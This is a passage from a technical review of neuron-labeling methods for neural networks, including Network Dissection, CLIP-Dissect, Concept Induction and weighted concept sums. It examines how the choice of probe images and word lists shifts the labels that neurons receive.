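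This bar is low but still well above chance. The unit fires on 0.5 percent of all pixels, so an unrelated word would add about one hit for every 199 misses. A word that meets the bar marks areas where the unit fires at least 11 times as often as average. This link exists in the probe data, but it can be indirect. A unit that responds only to vertical rails will fire unusually often on cradles, buses and fire escapes, so each of those words can enter the formula.

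For units that fire often, the score can be high without any such link. Mu and Andreas also labeled units in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, counting a unit as firing whenever its activation was above zero. One unit's formula requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes pairs whose second sentence contains "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". It scores 0.586, far above the sports-field unit's 0.17, but Mu and Andreas describe the unit's meaning as unclear. The formula is true of most sentence pairs, and if a unit fires on 59 percent of inputs, a formula true of every input scores 0.59.

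Other measures give a less flattering picture of longer formulas. La Rosa and colleagues compared single words with formulas of up to three words, using the strongest activations:

| Average over units | Single word | Up to three words |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of the unit's firing that falls inside the label's area | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Share of the label's area where the unit fires | 0.15 | 0.18 |
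| Share of images matching the label where the unit fires on the labeled area | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Similarity of the activations after hiding everything outside the label's area | 0.62 | 0.57 |

IoU rises by more than half, but the formulas capture hardly any more of the unit's firing, about 85 percent of which still falls outside the label. They do slightly worse on the last two measures. The researchers attribute the higher IoU to the longer formulas themselves.

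A search over billions of formulas could also find some that match a unit only by luck. La Rosa and Gilpin's tests on Broden partly check for this. Beam search scored about 54,000 formulas per unit, while their own algorithm finds the best of roughly 15 billion formulas of up to three words by ruling out large groups that cannot contain it. If lucky matches were common, their algorithm should have found much higher scores. But beam search had already found the best formula for 91 percent of the ResNet units, and for the rest the average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077. In two other networks, beam search missed the best formula for 23 and 39 percent of units, again with tiny differences in score.

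The labels changed more than the scores. In about three-quarters of the ResNet units where the searches disagreed, the best formula contained different concepts. Even formulas with the same score can suggest different things. For one unit, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to exclude both ball pits and flowers in dining rooms. The exact search found "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes only the flowers. The two formulas score the same because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the restriction on ball pits is untested.

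The untrained networks are the closest thing to a control for the effect of the words. They produced only default labels, so the specific labels in a trained network's strongest ranges reflect its training. A more direct control would measure how much the IoU of untrained or shuffled units rises as labels grow from one word to ten. No published work appears to report this.

### Concepts supplied by the user

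*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* lets users supply several lists of concepts, such as one of whole objects and another of their parts. The segmentation model assigns every pixel one concept from each list. The search can use one list, to describe a unit at one granularity, or all of them together.

The researchers first checked whether the segmentation model could replace human annotators. They labeled a scene-trained ResNet-18 twice with the same 150 concepts, once using human annotations and once using the segmentation model's. The two versions shared 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 percent of their labels across five activation ranges, ordered from weakest to strongest.

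The labels made with human annotations and those made with the model's agree most in the weak ranges, where default labels are common, and least in the strongest range, where labels are most specific. The average IoU in the strongest range was still similar, at 0.070 with human annotations and 0.079 with the model's. In a user study, people rated from 1 to 5 how many of a label's concepts appeared in the regions where a unit fired, and both sets averaged 3.53. Nearly half of the labels differ between the two sets, but neither the scores nor the ratings are a reason to prefer one set.

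Some of the differences are harmless, such as "CD player" in one version and "video player" in the other. To see how many were just differences in granularity, the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They merged mismatched concepts under a shared broader term, unless that term was as vague as "object" or "structure", and repeated the comparison. After three rounds, the list shrank from 150 concepts to 101.

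| Type of mismatch | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| WordNet has a suitable broader term | 4% |
| the concepts appear together in more than 75 percent of the images | 8% |
| they appear together in more than 50 percent | 17% |
| they rarely or never appear together | 19% |

Merging a third of the vocabulary resolved very few of the mismatches. Some of the rest remained because of gaps in WordNet, which gave no way to merge "cushion" and "pillow". In other cases, the two versions named different objects that shared a visual pattern, and the list had no word for that pattern.

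Adding a word for such a pattern may not help much. The segmentation models were trained on phrases like "a photo of a [object]", and the researchers found that changing the phrasing made the results worse. The researchers also expect these models to have trouble with abstract concepts such as patterns. Even if a user lists "vertical rails", the models may not mark them reliably in the images. Memory also limits the length of each list, so users can't enter all of the 10,000 most common English words.

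### Whether refining the vocabulary is safe

The user can compare the first labels with the images and revise the list of concepts. The original label for unit 1 included "trade name" and had an IoU of 0.093, while the images suggested shops and shop windows. The 150 concepts included neither. After the researchers added them, the new label included them and had a higher IoU. Mu and Andreas had already found that "shop window" was the best single word for unit 1 of a scene-trained ResNet-18, which is probably the same unit. They could find it because they used the larger Broden vocabulary, which contains the term.

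*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* presents this kind of refinement as safe. It argues that if a user suggests a concept that doesn't match the unit, the search will discard it because the old concepts score higher. This would hold if the marks for the old concepts stayed the same. But the segmentation model assigns each pixel only one concept from each list, so a new concept can take pixels away from the old ones.

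Suppose a unit fires on exactly 100 cat patches, in a collection that also has 100 dog patches. The label "cat" has an IoU of 1. The user then adds "animal" to the same list, and the model assigns that word to 40 of the cat patches and 40 of the dog patches. "Cat" now covers only 60 of the unit's 100 patches and scores 0.6. "Cat OR animal" covers all 100 but also 40 dog patches, so it scores 100/140, or 0.71, and wins. Adding "animal" has lowered the best score and put an unhelpful word in the label.

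The paper lists this risk among its limitations and recommends putting broad and narrow concepts in separate lists, which would prevent the problem with "animal". It also warns that a new word can shift the model's uncertain predictions for unrelated concepts, and that objects missing from a list get a wrong word from it. In the experiments, refinement caused no significant changes except in the parts of formulas that begin with AND NOT, so the risk may be small in practice, but the search doesn't rule it out.

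Even with stable marks, the search would discard only suggestions that fail to raise the IoU, so it would keep a wrong word that happens to overlap better with the unit. A user who keeps trying words until the score improves is also fitting the list to one set of images, so a fair test of the final label would need new images.

### The bird network and the pool table

The choice of words matters most when a network's task is far from the available annotations. The researchers studied a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They had no human annotations of the relevant concepts for these photographs, so they had to apply the older method with ADE20K, a dataset of annotated scenes. In the strongest activation range, the best-matching labels included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22.

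An IoU of 0.328 is eight times Network Dissection's cut-off. The label may be accurate for the scene images, where the unit's firing overlaps with pool tables. But CUB contains no pool tables, so the label doesn't help explain how the network recognizes birds. The images and the words both came from ADE20K, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the words.

Another comparison used the same bird photographs with two vocabularies. The first was the fixed set of everyday concepts that a segmentation model had learned, and in the strongest range most units received general labels such as "bird" or "animal". The second consisted of lists of bird species, colors, shapes and body parts. The average IoU in that range was 0.029 with the everyday concepts and 0.077 with the bird lists. The segmentation models also differed, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole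 gap.

Participants in the user study rated labels from the bird lists as more relevant to telling species apart than labels from the everyday vocabulary, at 4.30 out of 5 against 2.59. But the everyday labels scored higher, at 3.83 against 3.32, when participants rated how many of a label's concepts appeared in the highlighted regions. The label "bird" is hard to mark down when every picture shows a bird, even if the unit fires only on the wings.

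## How the test data change the labels

A unit in the bird network got the label "pool table" because ADE20K supplied both the photographs and the words. Most annotated datasets supply both, since somebody has to outline pool tables in photographs before a labeler can use the term. A researcher who picks a set of images therefore also picks a vocabulary, and changing the vocabulary usually means changing the images too.

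Even within one dataset, the images for different words can differ in more than the concept named. *CoProNN* (2024), which explains image classifiers through concepts, examined Broden's texture images. Those for "striped" showed animals such as tigers and fish, while those for "dotted" and "chequered" showed clothing or materials, or came from a drawing program. A unit that responds to animal skin could therefore match "striped" without responding to stripes.

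### One network, two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the choice of dataset matters. They ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet18 trained to recognize scenes, once with the 19,733 images of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal, both of which are part of Broden. In the layer they studied, 123 neurons passed the cut-off of 0.04 with both datasets.

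The main text reports that 60 of these neurons got very different labels from the two datasets, while the appendix lists 69. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but by either count about half the labels changed.

Some neurons' labels changed only in wording, and the researchers do not count these. Neuron 9 went from "plant" (0.082) to "potted plant" (0.194), and neuron 386 from "autobus" (0.067) to "bus" (0.200). Deciding which words are close enough takes judgment. The researchers treat "runway" and "airplane" as similar, but their appendix lists "car" and "bus" as very different.

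Other pairs are much harder to reconcile. The appendix scores both labels of each such neuron on both datasets:

| Neuron | Label from | Label | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | ADE20k | pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| 239 | Pascal | horse | 0.011 | 0.171 |
| 384 | ADE20k | washer | 0.043 | 0.000 |
| 384 | Pascal | bicycle | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| 257 | ADE20k | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 |
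| 257 | Pascal | bus | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 337 | ADE20k | water | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 337 | Pascal | boat | 0.031 | 0.109 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used the extra scores to test whether the labels disagree because the neurons detect more than one thing. Neuron 239, for example, might detect both pool tables and horses, with each dataset bringing out one of them. If a neuron did detect both things, they reasoned, the label from one dataset should also score above 0.04 on the other. That happened for only 7 of the 69 neurons, including neuron 337, so they conclude that polysemanticity does not explain the disagreements.

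The check can miss a match when the two datasets use different names for the same thing. For 20 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane", "train" or "potted plant", and in all 20 cases it scores 0.000 on ADE20k. ADE20k calls these things "autobus", "plane", "railroad train" and "plant", so the zeros probably mean that the Pascal word was missing from its list. Neuron 257 could respond to both tents and buses, and the check would not reveal it.

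### Why the same word scores differently

Neuron 239's IoU for "horse" is 0.171 on Pascal but only 0.011 on ADE20k. Both datasets include the label, since both scores are above zero, so the difference has to come from the images and how people annotated them.

One likely reason is that some objects are much rarer in one collection than in the other. Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. As with colors in Network Dissection, a concept's IoU cannot exceed the ratio between the area it covers and the area where the unit fires. If a unit fires on 0.5 percent of all pixels, a concept that covers less than 0.02 percent can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the unit detects it perfectly. If a horse fills a tenth of any photograph it appears in, horses would have to appear in at least one photograph in 500, or about 40 of ADE20k's images, before any unit could count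 as a horse detector.

The firing level may matter even more, because Network Dissection sets it so that only the strongest 0.5 percent of a unit's activations in the dataset count. If the dataset has almost no horses, most of a horse detector's strongest 0.5 percent has to fall on something else, perhaps pool tables, and the labeler names that instead. Keeping the firing level from one dataset when labeling with the other would test this explanation, but Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report doing so.

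Both labels may also stand in for a pattern without a name, as cradles and fire escapes did for the vertical-rails unit. Neuron 384 might respond to large round parts, which washing machines and bicycles both have, but this is only a guess based on the labels.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images. To compare how closely the two datasets do so, they retrained the network's last layer on each one to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7 percent of images with ADE20k and 63.7 percent with Pascal. Their advice therefore makes "pool table" the safer label for neuron 239, although "horse" has the higher IoU. The advice suits a researcher who wants to know what a neuron does in ordinary use, but it is less helpful to someone worried about unusual inputs, who may care more about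 the neuron's response to horses.

### Words that are hard to learn, and too many of them

Annotators choose a dataset's words for their own purposes, so a network may never have learned some of the concepts those words name. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognize Broden's concepts from the features of an image network, and compared the classifiers' success with a scene network's success at recognizing its own classes. On a scale adjusted for how common each concept is, the median score was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3 percent, while the concepts "toilet" and "bathtub" scored 39.9 and 11.1 percent.

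If a network can barely recognize bathtubs, it probably doesn't recognize bathrooms by first finding the bathtub, and a unit labeled "bathtub" may well respond to something else that appears alongside one. The comparison favors the scenes, though, because a whole network was trained to recognize them, while each concept got only a simple classifier using features learned for another task.

The researchers also asked 125 people to work with explanations that list the concepts counting for or against a prediction. Participants spotted 72 percent of the concepts present in a photograph when given 8 concepts, and 57 percent when given 32. When offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum of 32. This limit applies to the number of concepts a person reads in one explanation,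 so a labeler can still search a vocabulary of thousands of words and return just one.

### Changing only the images or only the words

The ADE20k and Pascal comparison changed both the images and the word list, so it cannot show how many of the total 60 or 69 neurons to attribute to each change. Other experiments come closer to changing only one at a time.

Yan and colleagues kept the words and drew new sets of probe images at random from the original set. Each new set was the same size but repeated some images and left out others. They then counted how often Network Dissection gave a unit its most frequent label:

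| Network | Share of draws with the most frequent label | Labels needed to cover 90 percent of draws |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 7.0 |

In ConvNeXt, a typical unit's label is unstable even when the test images are redrawn from the same collection. This instability reflects only chance in sampling, because redrawing cannot add kinds of images that the collection lacks. A new dataset would probably change more labels.

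Chance affects IoU more than plain accuracy, for which the margin *r* was about 0.023 with 10,000 probe inputs and 1,000 words. For IoU, Yan and colleagues use the same formula but count only the *n* inputs on which the unit fires or the concept is present. If that is 1 percent of the inputs, *n* is 100 and *r* rises to 0.23. Most IoU scores in Network Dissection are smaller than that, so the guarantee does little to establish which of two rare concepts fits a unit better.

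Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran a test with the words fixed, using TCAV. TCAV starts from a word and finds the direction in a layer's activations that best separates images with the concept from images without it. They found one direction per dataset for each of 32 words that both datasets contain. Each direction recognized its concept well in its own dataset, but the two directions for a word had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The similarity ranged from −0.02 for "rock" to 0.27 for "ceiling".

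The direction found for "ceiling" with ADE20k is quite different from the one found with Pascal. The network may still represent ceilings in only one way, because neurons often fire together, which allows very different directions to separate the same images about equally well. Testing each direction on the other dataset would show whether they are interchangeable, but the paper does not report that test.

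*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) ran the reverse experiment, keeping the neurons fixed and changing the vocabulary. It describes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts and scores the description by how well the activations it predicts correlate with the real ones. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.377 with a list of 8,438 class names, Broden labels and common nouns. It was 0.356 with the 20,000 most common English words and 0.338 with the 1,000 ImageNet class names alone.

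The longest list did not do best, perhaps because it lacks some of the precise class names. The differences are modest, but many labels can change even when average scores are similar, as happened when a segmentation model replaced the human annotators.

Segmentation models could in principle show whether changing the images or changing the vocabulary alters more labels. With the method in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, a researcher can mark one list of words in two image collections, then two lists in one collection, and count the changed labels each time. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a single network.

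### Concept Induction

Adding words that no annotator used can also make the vocabulary less dependent on the images. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, do this with Concept Induction, a search based on formal logic. They trained a network to sort ADE20K photographs into ten kinds of scene and labeled the 64 neurons of a late layer.

For each neuron, they collected images that activate it (positive examples) and images that do not (negative examples). Software linked the objects annotated in each image to a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. The search then looked for a description *E* that fits the positive examples and not the negative ones, and scored it by

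$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{\text{positive examples that } E \text{ fits} + \text{negative examples that } E \text{ does not fit}}{\text{all examples}}$$

The hierarchy has two million classes, but the image annotations limit which of them can become labels. An image is linked to the hierarchy only through its annotated objects, and only if an object's name exactly matches a class name. The hierarchy can supply a broader term for an annotated object, but it can't supply "vertical rails" if nobody annotated rails.

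The researchers then search the web for pictures that match the proposed label and run them through the network. They confirm the label if at least 80 percent of these pictures activate the neuron. This is the method's most useful step, because a confirmed label has passed a test on at least one new set of images.

Nineteen neurons passed with ADE20K. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with the SUN2012 scene dataset and confirmed 32 of 64 neurons. Of those, 29 also responded significantly more strongly to pictures of their own label than to pictures of other neurons' labels. The result supports the researchers' conclusion that the method carries over to a new dataset.

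The network and its training task changed along with the test data, so the comparison does not show that SUN2012 yields better labels than ADE20K. InceptionV3 replaced ResNet50V2. Nine of the ten scene categories in the training task stayed the same, but snowy mountains replaced conference rooms, and 7 of the 32 confirmed labels name snowy mountains or snow and mountains. The neurons with those labels may simply reflect a category that the earlier network was not trained to recognize.

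### The BERT illusion

In language models, a change of data can alter a neuron's apparent meaning even when people label it without a fixed word list. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an early language model, with four collections of text: questions from Quora, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and books. In each collection, people read the sentences that activated a neuron most and described any pattern they saw.

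The same neuron could seem to stand for one simple concept in one collection of test data and a different concept in another. The researchers conclude that such neurons encode something far more complex.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space, and partly to the texts, since each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English. As an invented example of how these can combine, suppose a neuron's activation is *m* + *d*, where *m* is high for sentences about music and *d* is high for sentences with dates. In a collection where *m* varies from 0 to 10 and *d* only from 0 to 1, the sentences that activate the neuron most are all about music. In a collection where the ranges are reversed, they all contain dates. Each set looks coherent, so a labeler who saw only one would miss that the neuron responds to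 both music and dates.

The annotators could write any description they liked, so a gap in a fixed vocabulary cannot explain why the meanings changed. The study is therefore better evidence for the effect of data alone than the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal. However, the annotators could still only name patterns that appeared in the sentences they saw.

Random combinations of neurons produced the same illusion, so a clear pattern in the top sentences does not show that a neuron has a special role. The rotation test on AlexNet seems to conflict with this, since random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. However, the two results come from different networks and different tests. IoU falls when a concept appears and the unit does not fire, whereas someone who reads only the top sentences never sees those cases.

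The choice of text remains an issue for newer work. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that most neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the results came from, and proposed testing the same neurons on gibberish, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, where a pattern found in ordinary text might not hold.

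## A word list chosen by the researcher: CLIP-Dissect

With CLIP-Dissect, the researcher can pick any collection of images and any list of words, instead of taking both from an annotated dataset. A model called CLIP estimates how well each word fits each image, so nobody has to annotate the images, and the researcher can change the vocabulary by editing a text file. *CLIP-Dissect* reports that labeling five layers of a ResNet-50 took under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection.

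CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the embeddings of images and texts lie in a shared space. Training moves each image's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. CLIP can then sort images into any classes a user names by finding the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's.

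### From a word list to a label

The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the embedding of every probe image and every word. Multiply them to fill a matrix *P*, with one row per image and one column per word, in which each entry measures how well a word fits an image.
2. Run the images through the network under study and record the unit's activation on each. If the unit produces a map, average it to get one number per image.
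3. Compare the unit's list of activations with each column of *P*, and label the unit with the word whose column is most similar.

The averaging in step 2 discards the position at which the unit fired, which Network Dissection uses.

With the same images and words, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 16 percent of a network's output units when step 3 used cosine similarity and 95 percent when it used a measure called SoftWPMI. The researchers think cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit.

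SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information) uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. It first turns CLIP's scores for an image *x* into probabilities:

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{aP_{x,t}}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{aP_{x,v}}}$$

Here *t* is a word, *V* is the word list, and the constant *a*, set to 10, controls how strongly the probabilities favor the best-fitting words. The next step measures how well the word fits the images of unit *u* as a group:

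$$F(u,t) = \prod_{x} \left[1 - m_u(x) + m_u(x)\, p(t \mid x)\right]$$

The weight *m* falls from 0.998 for the unit's strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. An image with zero weight contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect. For an image with a weight near 1, the factor is close to the word's probability. The final score is

$$\text{sim}(u,t) = \log F(u,t) - \lambda \log\left[\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} F(j,t)\right]$$

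where *C* is the set of units in the same layer. The second term penalizes words that fit many units. The researchers set λ to 1, which makes the score the logarithm of a ratio between the word's fit to this unit and its average fit across the layer.

Suppose "animal" has a fit of 0.4 for one unit and 0.2 on average, while "terrier" has a fit of 0.1 for that unit and 0.01 on average. (Real values are far smaller, but only the ratios matter.) "Animal" fits the unit's images better, but its fit is 2 times its average, while the fit of "terrier" is 10 times its average. CLIP-Dissect therefore labels the unit "terrier".

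The penalty makes a unit's label depend on the other units in its layer. If the layer contained many terrier units, the average fit of "terrier" might be 0.08. The ratio for "terrier" would then be 1.25, and the unit's label would change to "animal" even though the unit itself had not changed.

The score also depends on the rest of the word list. The probabilities for one image add up to 1, so adding a word lowers the probability of every other word. Adding words can lower a unit's top score with SoftWPMI, but never with Network Dissection.

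### Changing the words and keeping the images

To test the effect of the word list, the researchers labeled the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each output unit stands for one of 1,000 classes, so its correct label is the class name. They used ImageNet's validation images throughout and changed only the list. To measure how close each label came to the class name, they embedded both with mpnet, a model for short texts, and computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings.

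| Word list | Average similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

Among the lists of common words, longer ones did better, presumably because they are more likely to contain a word close to the class name. But Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts did as well as 3,000 common words, so length isn't the only factor.

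The class names score 0.97 because that list contains the exact answer for every unit. The lists of common words hold only single words, so they don't include names like "sea lion". The 95 percent accuracy also comes from using the class names. The researchers calculate accuracy only when the list contains the correct answers, since otherwise even a perfect labeler would score zero. With the class names, the labeler only has to match 1,000 units to 1,000 names. For a hidden unit, nobody knows in advance whether the right word is on the list.

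The researchers also kept the 20,000 words and changed the images. The similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.39 with Broden's images, and to 0.37 with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Replacing the images lowered the similarity slightly more than cutting the list to 3,000 words did. This is close to the missing comparison between changing the images and changing the words, although it measures how close the labels are to a correct answer rather than how many labels change.

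The researchers also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection using the same images and words, both from Broden. They took a network trained to recognize scenes and examined the 267 output units whose class names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect named 58 percent of these units correctly and Network Dissection 44 percent, even though Network Dissection had the human annotations. Vocabulary therefore doesn't explain all the differences between the two methods' labels.

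### What output units reveal about hidden ones

Output units are unusually easy to label because training pushes each one to respond to a single class that already has a name. Nothing pushes a hidden unit to respond to only one thing, or to something English has a word for. Success on output units therefore shows that a labeler can find the right word when the list contains it, but not how often the list contains the right word for a hidden unit.

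For hidden units, the researchers relied on human judgment. They drew 50 units at random from each of five layers in two networks and labeled them using the 20,000 common words. Two evaluators saw the ten images that activated each unit most and said whether the label matched, with "yes" counting as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average score was 0.655.

*CLIP-Dissect* generously describes this as a good match for 65.5 percent of the units. The average would be the same if the evaluators had said "yes" to 31 percent of the labels and "maybe" to the rest. The scores also varied by layer, from about 0.81 in the first layer of each network to 0.41 in a middle layer of the scene network.

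In a later study, paid online raters scored labels for more units, along with words picked at random from the list as a control. On a scale from 1 to 5, the labels averaged 3.57 and the random words 2.61. The labels did clearly better than chance, but the raters were fairly tolerant of wrong ones.

Both studies used only the ten images that activated each unit most strongly. When the researchers sampled more widely, the labels generally still fitted images from the top 0.1 percent of activations. Images from the top 1 and 5 percent were often only slightly related to the label, though color labels fitted better.

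Another test avoids human judgment. For each ImageNet image, the researchers found the unit in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the network's prediction, then guessed the image's class by choosing the class name closest to that unit's label. The guess was right for 10.3 percent of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 3.4 percent with Network Dissection's, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. The labels do contain information about hidden units, but the test doesn't show how much of CLIP-Dissect's advantage comes from its method and how much from its word list, because Network Dissection takes its labels from Broden, which lacks most of ImageNet's class names.

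### Deciding when the best word is good enough

Some word always has the highest score, even when a unit responds to nothing recognizable. One first-layer unit got the label "music", although human annotators found no clear concept for it. CLIP-Dissect therefore needs a cut-off too.

The researchers used the two evaluators' ratings to set a cutoff for interpretability. They chose a SoftWPMI score of 0.16, the lowest at which the labels that pass have an average rating of at least 0.75. By this standard, 70 percent of the units in the scene network and 78 percent of those in the ImageNet network are interpretable.

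This cut-off has a clearer justification than Network Dissection's 0.04, but it doesn't sharply separate good labels from bad ones. Labels below it still averaged 0.53, so evaluators at least partly accepted many labels of "uninterpretable" units. The 0.75 target is also a choice, and a stricter one would have classified fewer units as interpretable.

A score of 0.16 means that the word fits the unit's images only about 1.17 times as well as it fits those of the average unit. The ratio is probably so small because CLIP spreads its probabilities over 20,000 words. With a list of 1,000 words, each word would get a larger share and the scores would change, so a researcher who edits the list should also recalibrate the cut-off.

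### Bird labels from images without birds

CLIP-Dissect can also name things that the probe images don't show. CIFAR-100 contains no birds or dogs, but with its images as the probe set, CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct species for 22 of ImageNet's 59 bird output units and the correct breed for 46 of its 118 dog units. That is 37 and 39 percent, not far below the 46 percent for all output units with the same images. Network Dissection couldn't do this, because a concept that never appears in the images has an IoU of zero.

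The units for the little blue heron and the great white heron got their correct labels from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. This presumably worked because those pictures share features with pictures of herons, such as a long neck or blue water, and the units and CLIP respond to similar features despite being trained separately.

This makes the probe images less of a limit on the vocabulary, but it also makes the labels harder to check. A person who saw images of dolphins and dinosaurs would wrongly reject the label "little blue heron", which is the output unit's class name. A hidden unit has no class name to check against, so a similarly odd label could be a correct inference or a mistake by CLIP, and the images alone don't show which.

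CLIP makes mistakes of this kind, often by naming an object or setting that tends to accompany what the unit detects. For a first-layer unit that probably responds to stripes, CLIP-Dissect chose the label "zebra", and for one that probably responds to blue, it chose "underwater". Human annotators made the second mistake too. CLIP-Dissect labeled other units "stripes", so a missing word probably doesn't explain "zebra". It also failed to recognize that another unit responds to white backgrounds.

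The labels therefore depend on CLIP's associations as well as the word list. A word is of little use if CLIP can't recognize what it names, and the researchers warn that the method may fail on specialized material such as astronomical images.

### Weighted sums of words

Even a correct label for the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly leaves out most of what the unit does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured this by setting units of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recording the change in the network's accuracy and error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On average, the top 100 images accounted for only 1.5 percent of a unit's total effect.

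They therefore describe each unit with a weighted sum that predicts its activation on any image:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, p(c_i \mid x)$$

Here *p* is the probability that concept *c* appears in image *x*, and *w* is the weight of that concept. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP. SigLIP scores each concept separately, so several concepts can have high probabilities at once, and adding a word doesn't change the other probabilities.

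A regression that favors few nonzero weights produces a shortlist of concepts. A search then adds concepts from this list one at a time, up to ten, as long as each noticeably improves the predictions on images set aside for this purpose. A ResNet-50 unit ends up with between four and five concepts on average.

The sum for unit 136, for example, gives high weights to "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled", which match the images that activate the unit most strongly. The unit also responds, more weakly, to dogs and similar animals, but labels based on the strongest images leave these out. The researchers treat snow and dogs as two distinct roles, although pictures of sled dogs might connect them.

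A separate SigLIP model scores each explanation by estimating which of the explanation's concepts appear in new images. The weighted sum of those concepts gives a predicted activation for each image, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The average score was 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's single words and 0.38 for weighted sums made with SigLIP.

When the researchers compared three word lists with this method, their 8,438 selected concepts did better than 20,000 common words, so relevance can matter more than size. The 1,000 ImageNet class names did worst, although they were by far the best in the experiment on output units. The two experiments used different methods and measures, but the results suggest that a list that suits output units may be too narrow for hidden units.

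The model that supplies the probabilities made a bigger difference than the list. With the selected concepts, replacing SigLIP with an older CLIP model lowered the average correlation from 0.377 to 0.324. Part of this drop may come from the test itself, since the scorer is also a SigLIP model and may give higher scores to explanations made with a similar model. When the researchers used a CLIP model as the scorer instead, the average for explanations made with SigLIP fell from 0.377 to 0.296, while the average for explanations made with human labels fell only from 0.292 to 0.255.

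The researchers propose applying the method to SAE features, which they expect to be easier to explain than neurons, but their experiments cover only neurons.

### Testing whether a list is large enough

None of these comparisons shows how long a list needs to be. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested this for CLIP's own predictions. They replaced CLIP's embeddings with scores for concept lists of different lengths and counted how often the predicted class stayed the same. The full list had 4,751 concepts that a language model proposed for ImageNet's classes, and the shorter lists were random samples from it.

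| Number of concepts | Agreement with CLIP's prediction |
|---|---|
| 250 | 69% |
| 500 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 2,000 | 92% |
| 3,000 | 93% |
| 4,751 | 93% |

Agreement levels off at about 3,000 concepts, but this doesn't show that 3,000 words cover what CLIP represents. Each concept starts as the CLIP embedding of its phrase, and training adjusts it to make the predictions match CLIP's. Without training, accuracy was close to zero. When Ozdemir and colleagues dropped the part of training that keeps each concept near its original phrase, accuracy rose slightly.

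The number of adjustable directions may therefore matter more than the words attached to them. This CLIP model's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so a list of 250 or 500 concepts must lose information whatever the concepts are.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, test a word list differently. They translate a network's representation of an image into CLIP's space, erase every concept on the list, translate the result back and check whether the prediction changes. If it stays the same for many images, the network must be using something the list doesn't cover. They started with 1,500 words from image captions and used the test to look for the shortest list that was still sufficient. They settled on 150 to 300 concepts, depending on the network.

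This test has a similar weakness. One of the erasure methods that Canizales and colleagues use removes every part of the representation that points in the direction of a listed word. Their CLIP space has 512 dimensions, so 512 words with independent directions would erase everything, whatever they meant. A list of 300 can remove more than half of the dimensions. Erasing the same number of random directions would show how much of the effect depends on the words.

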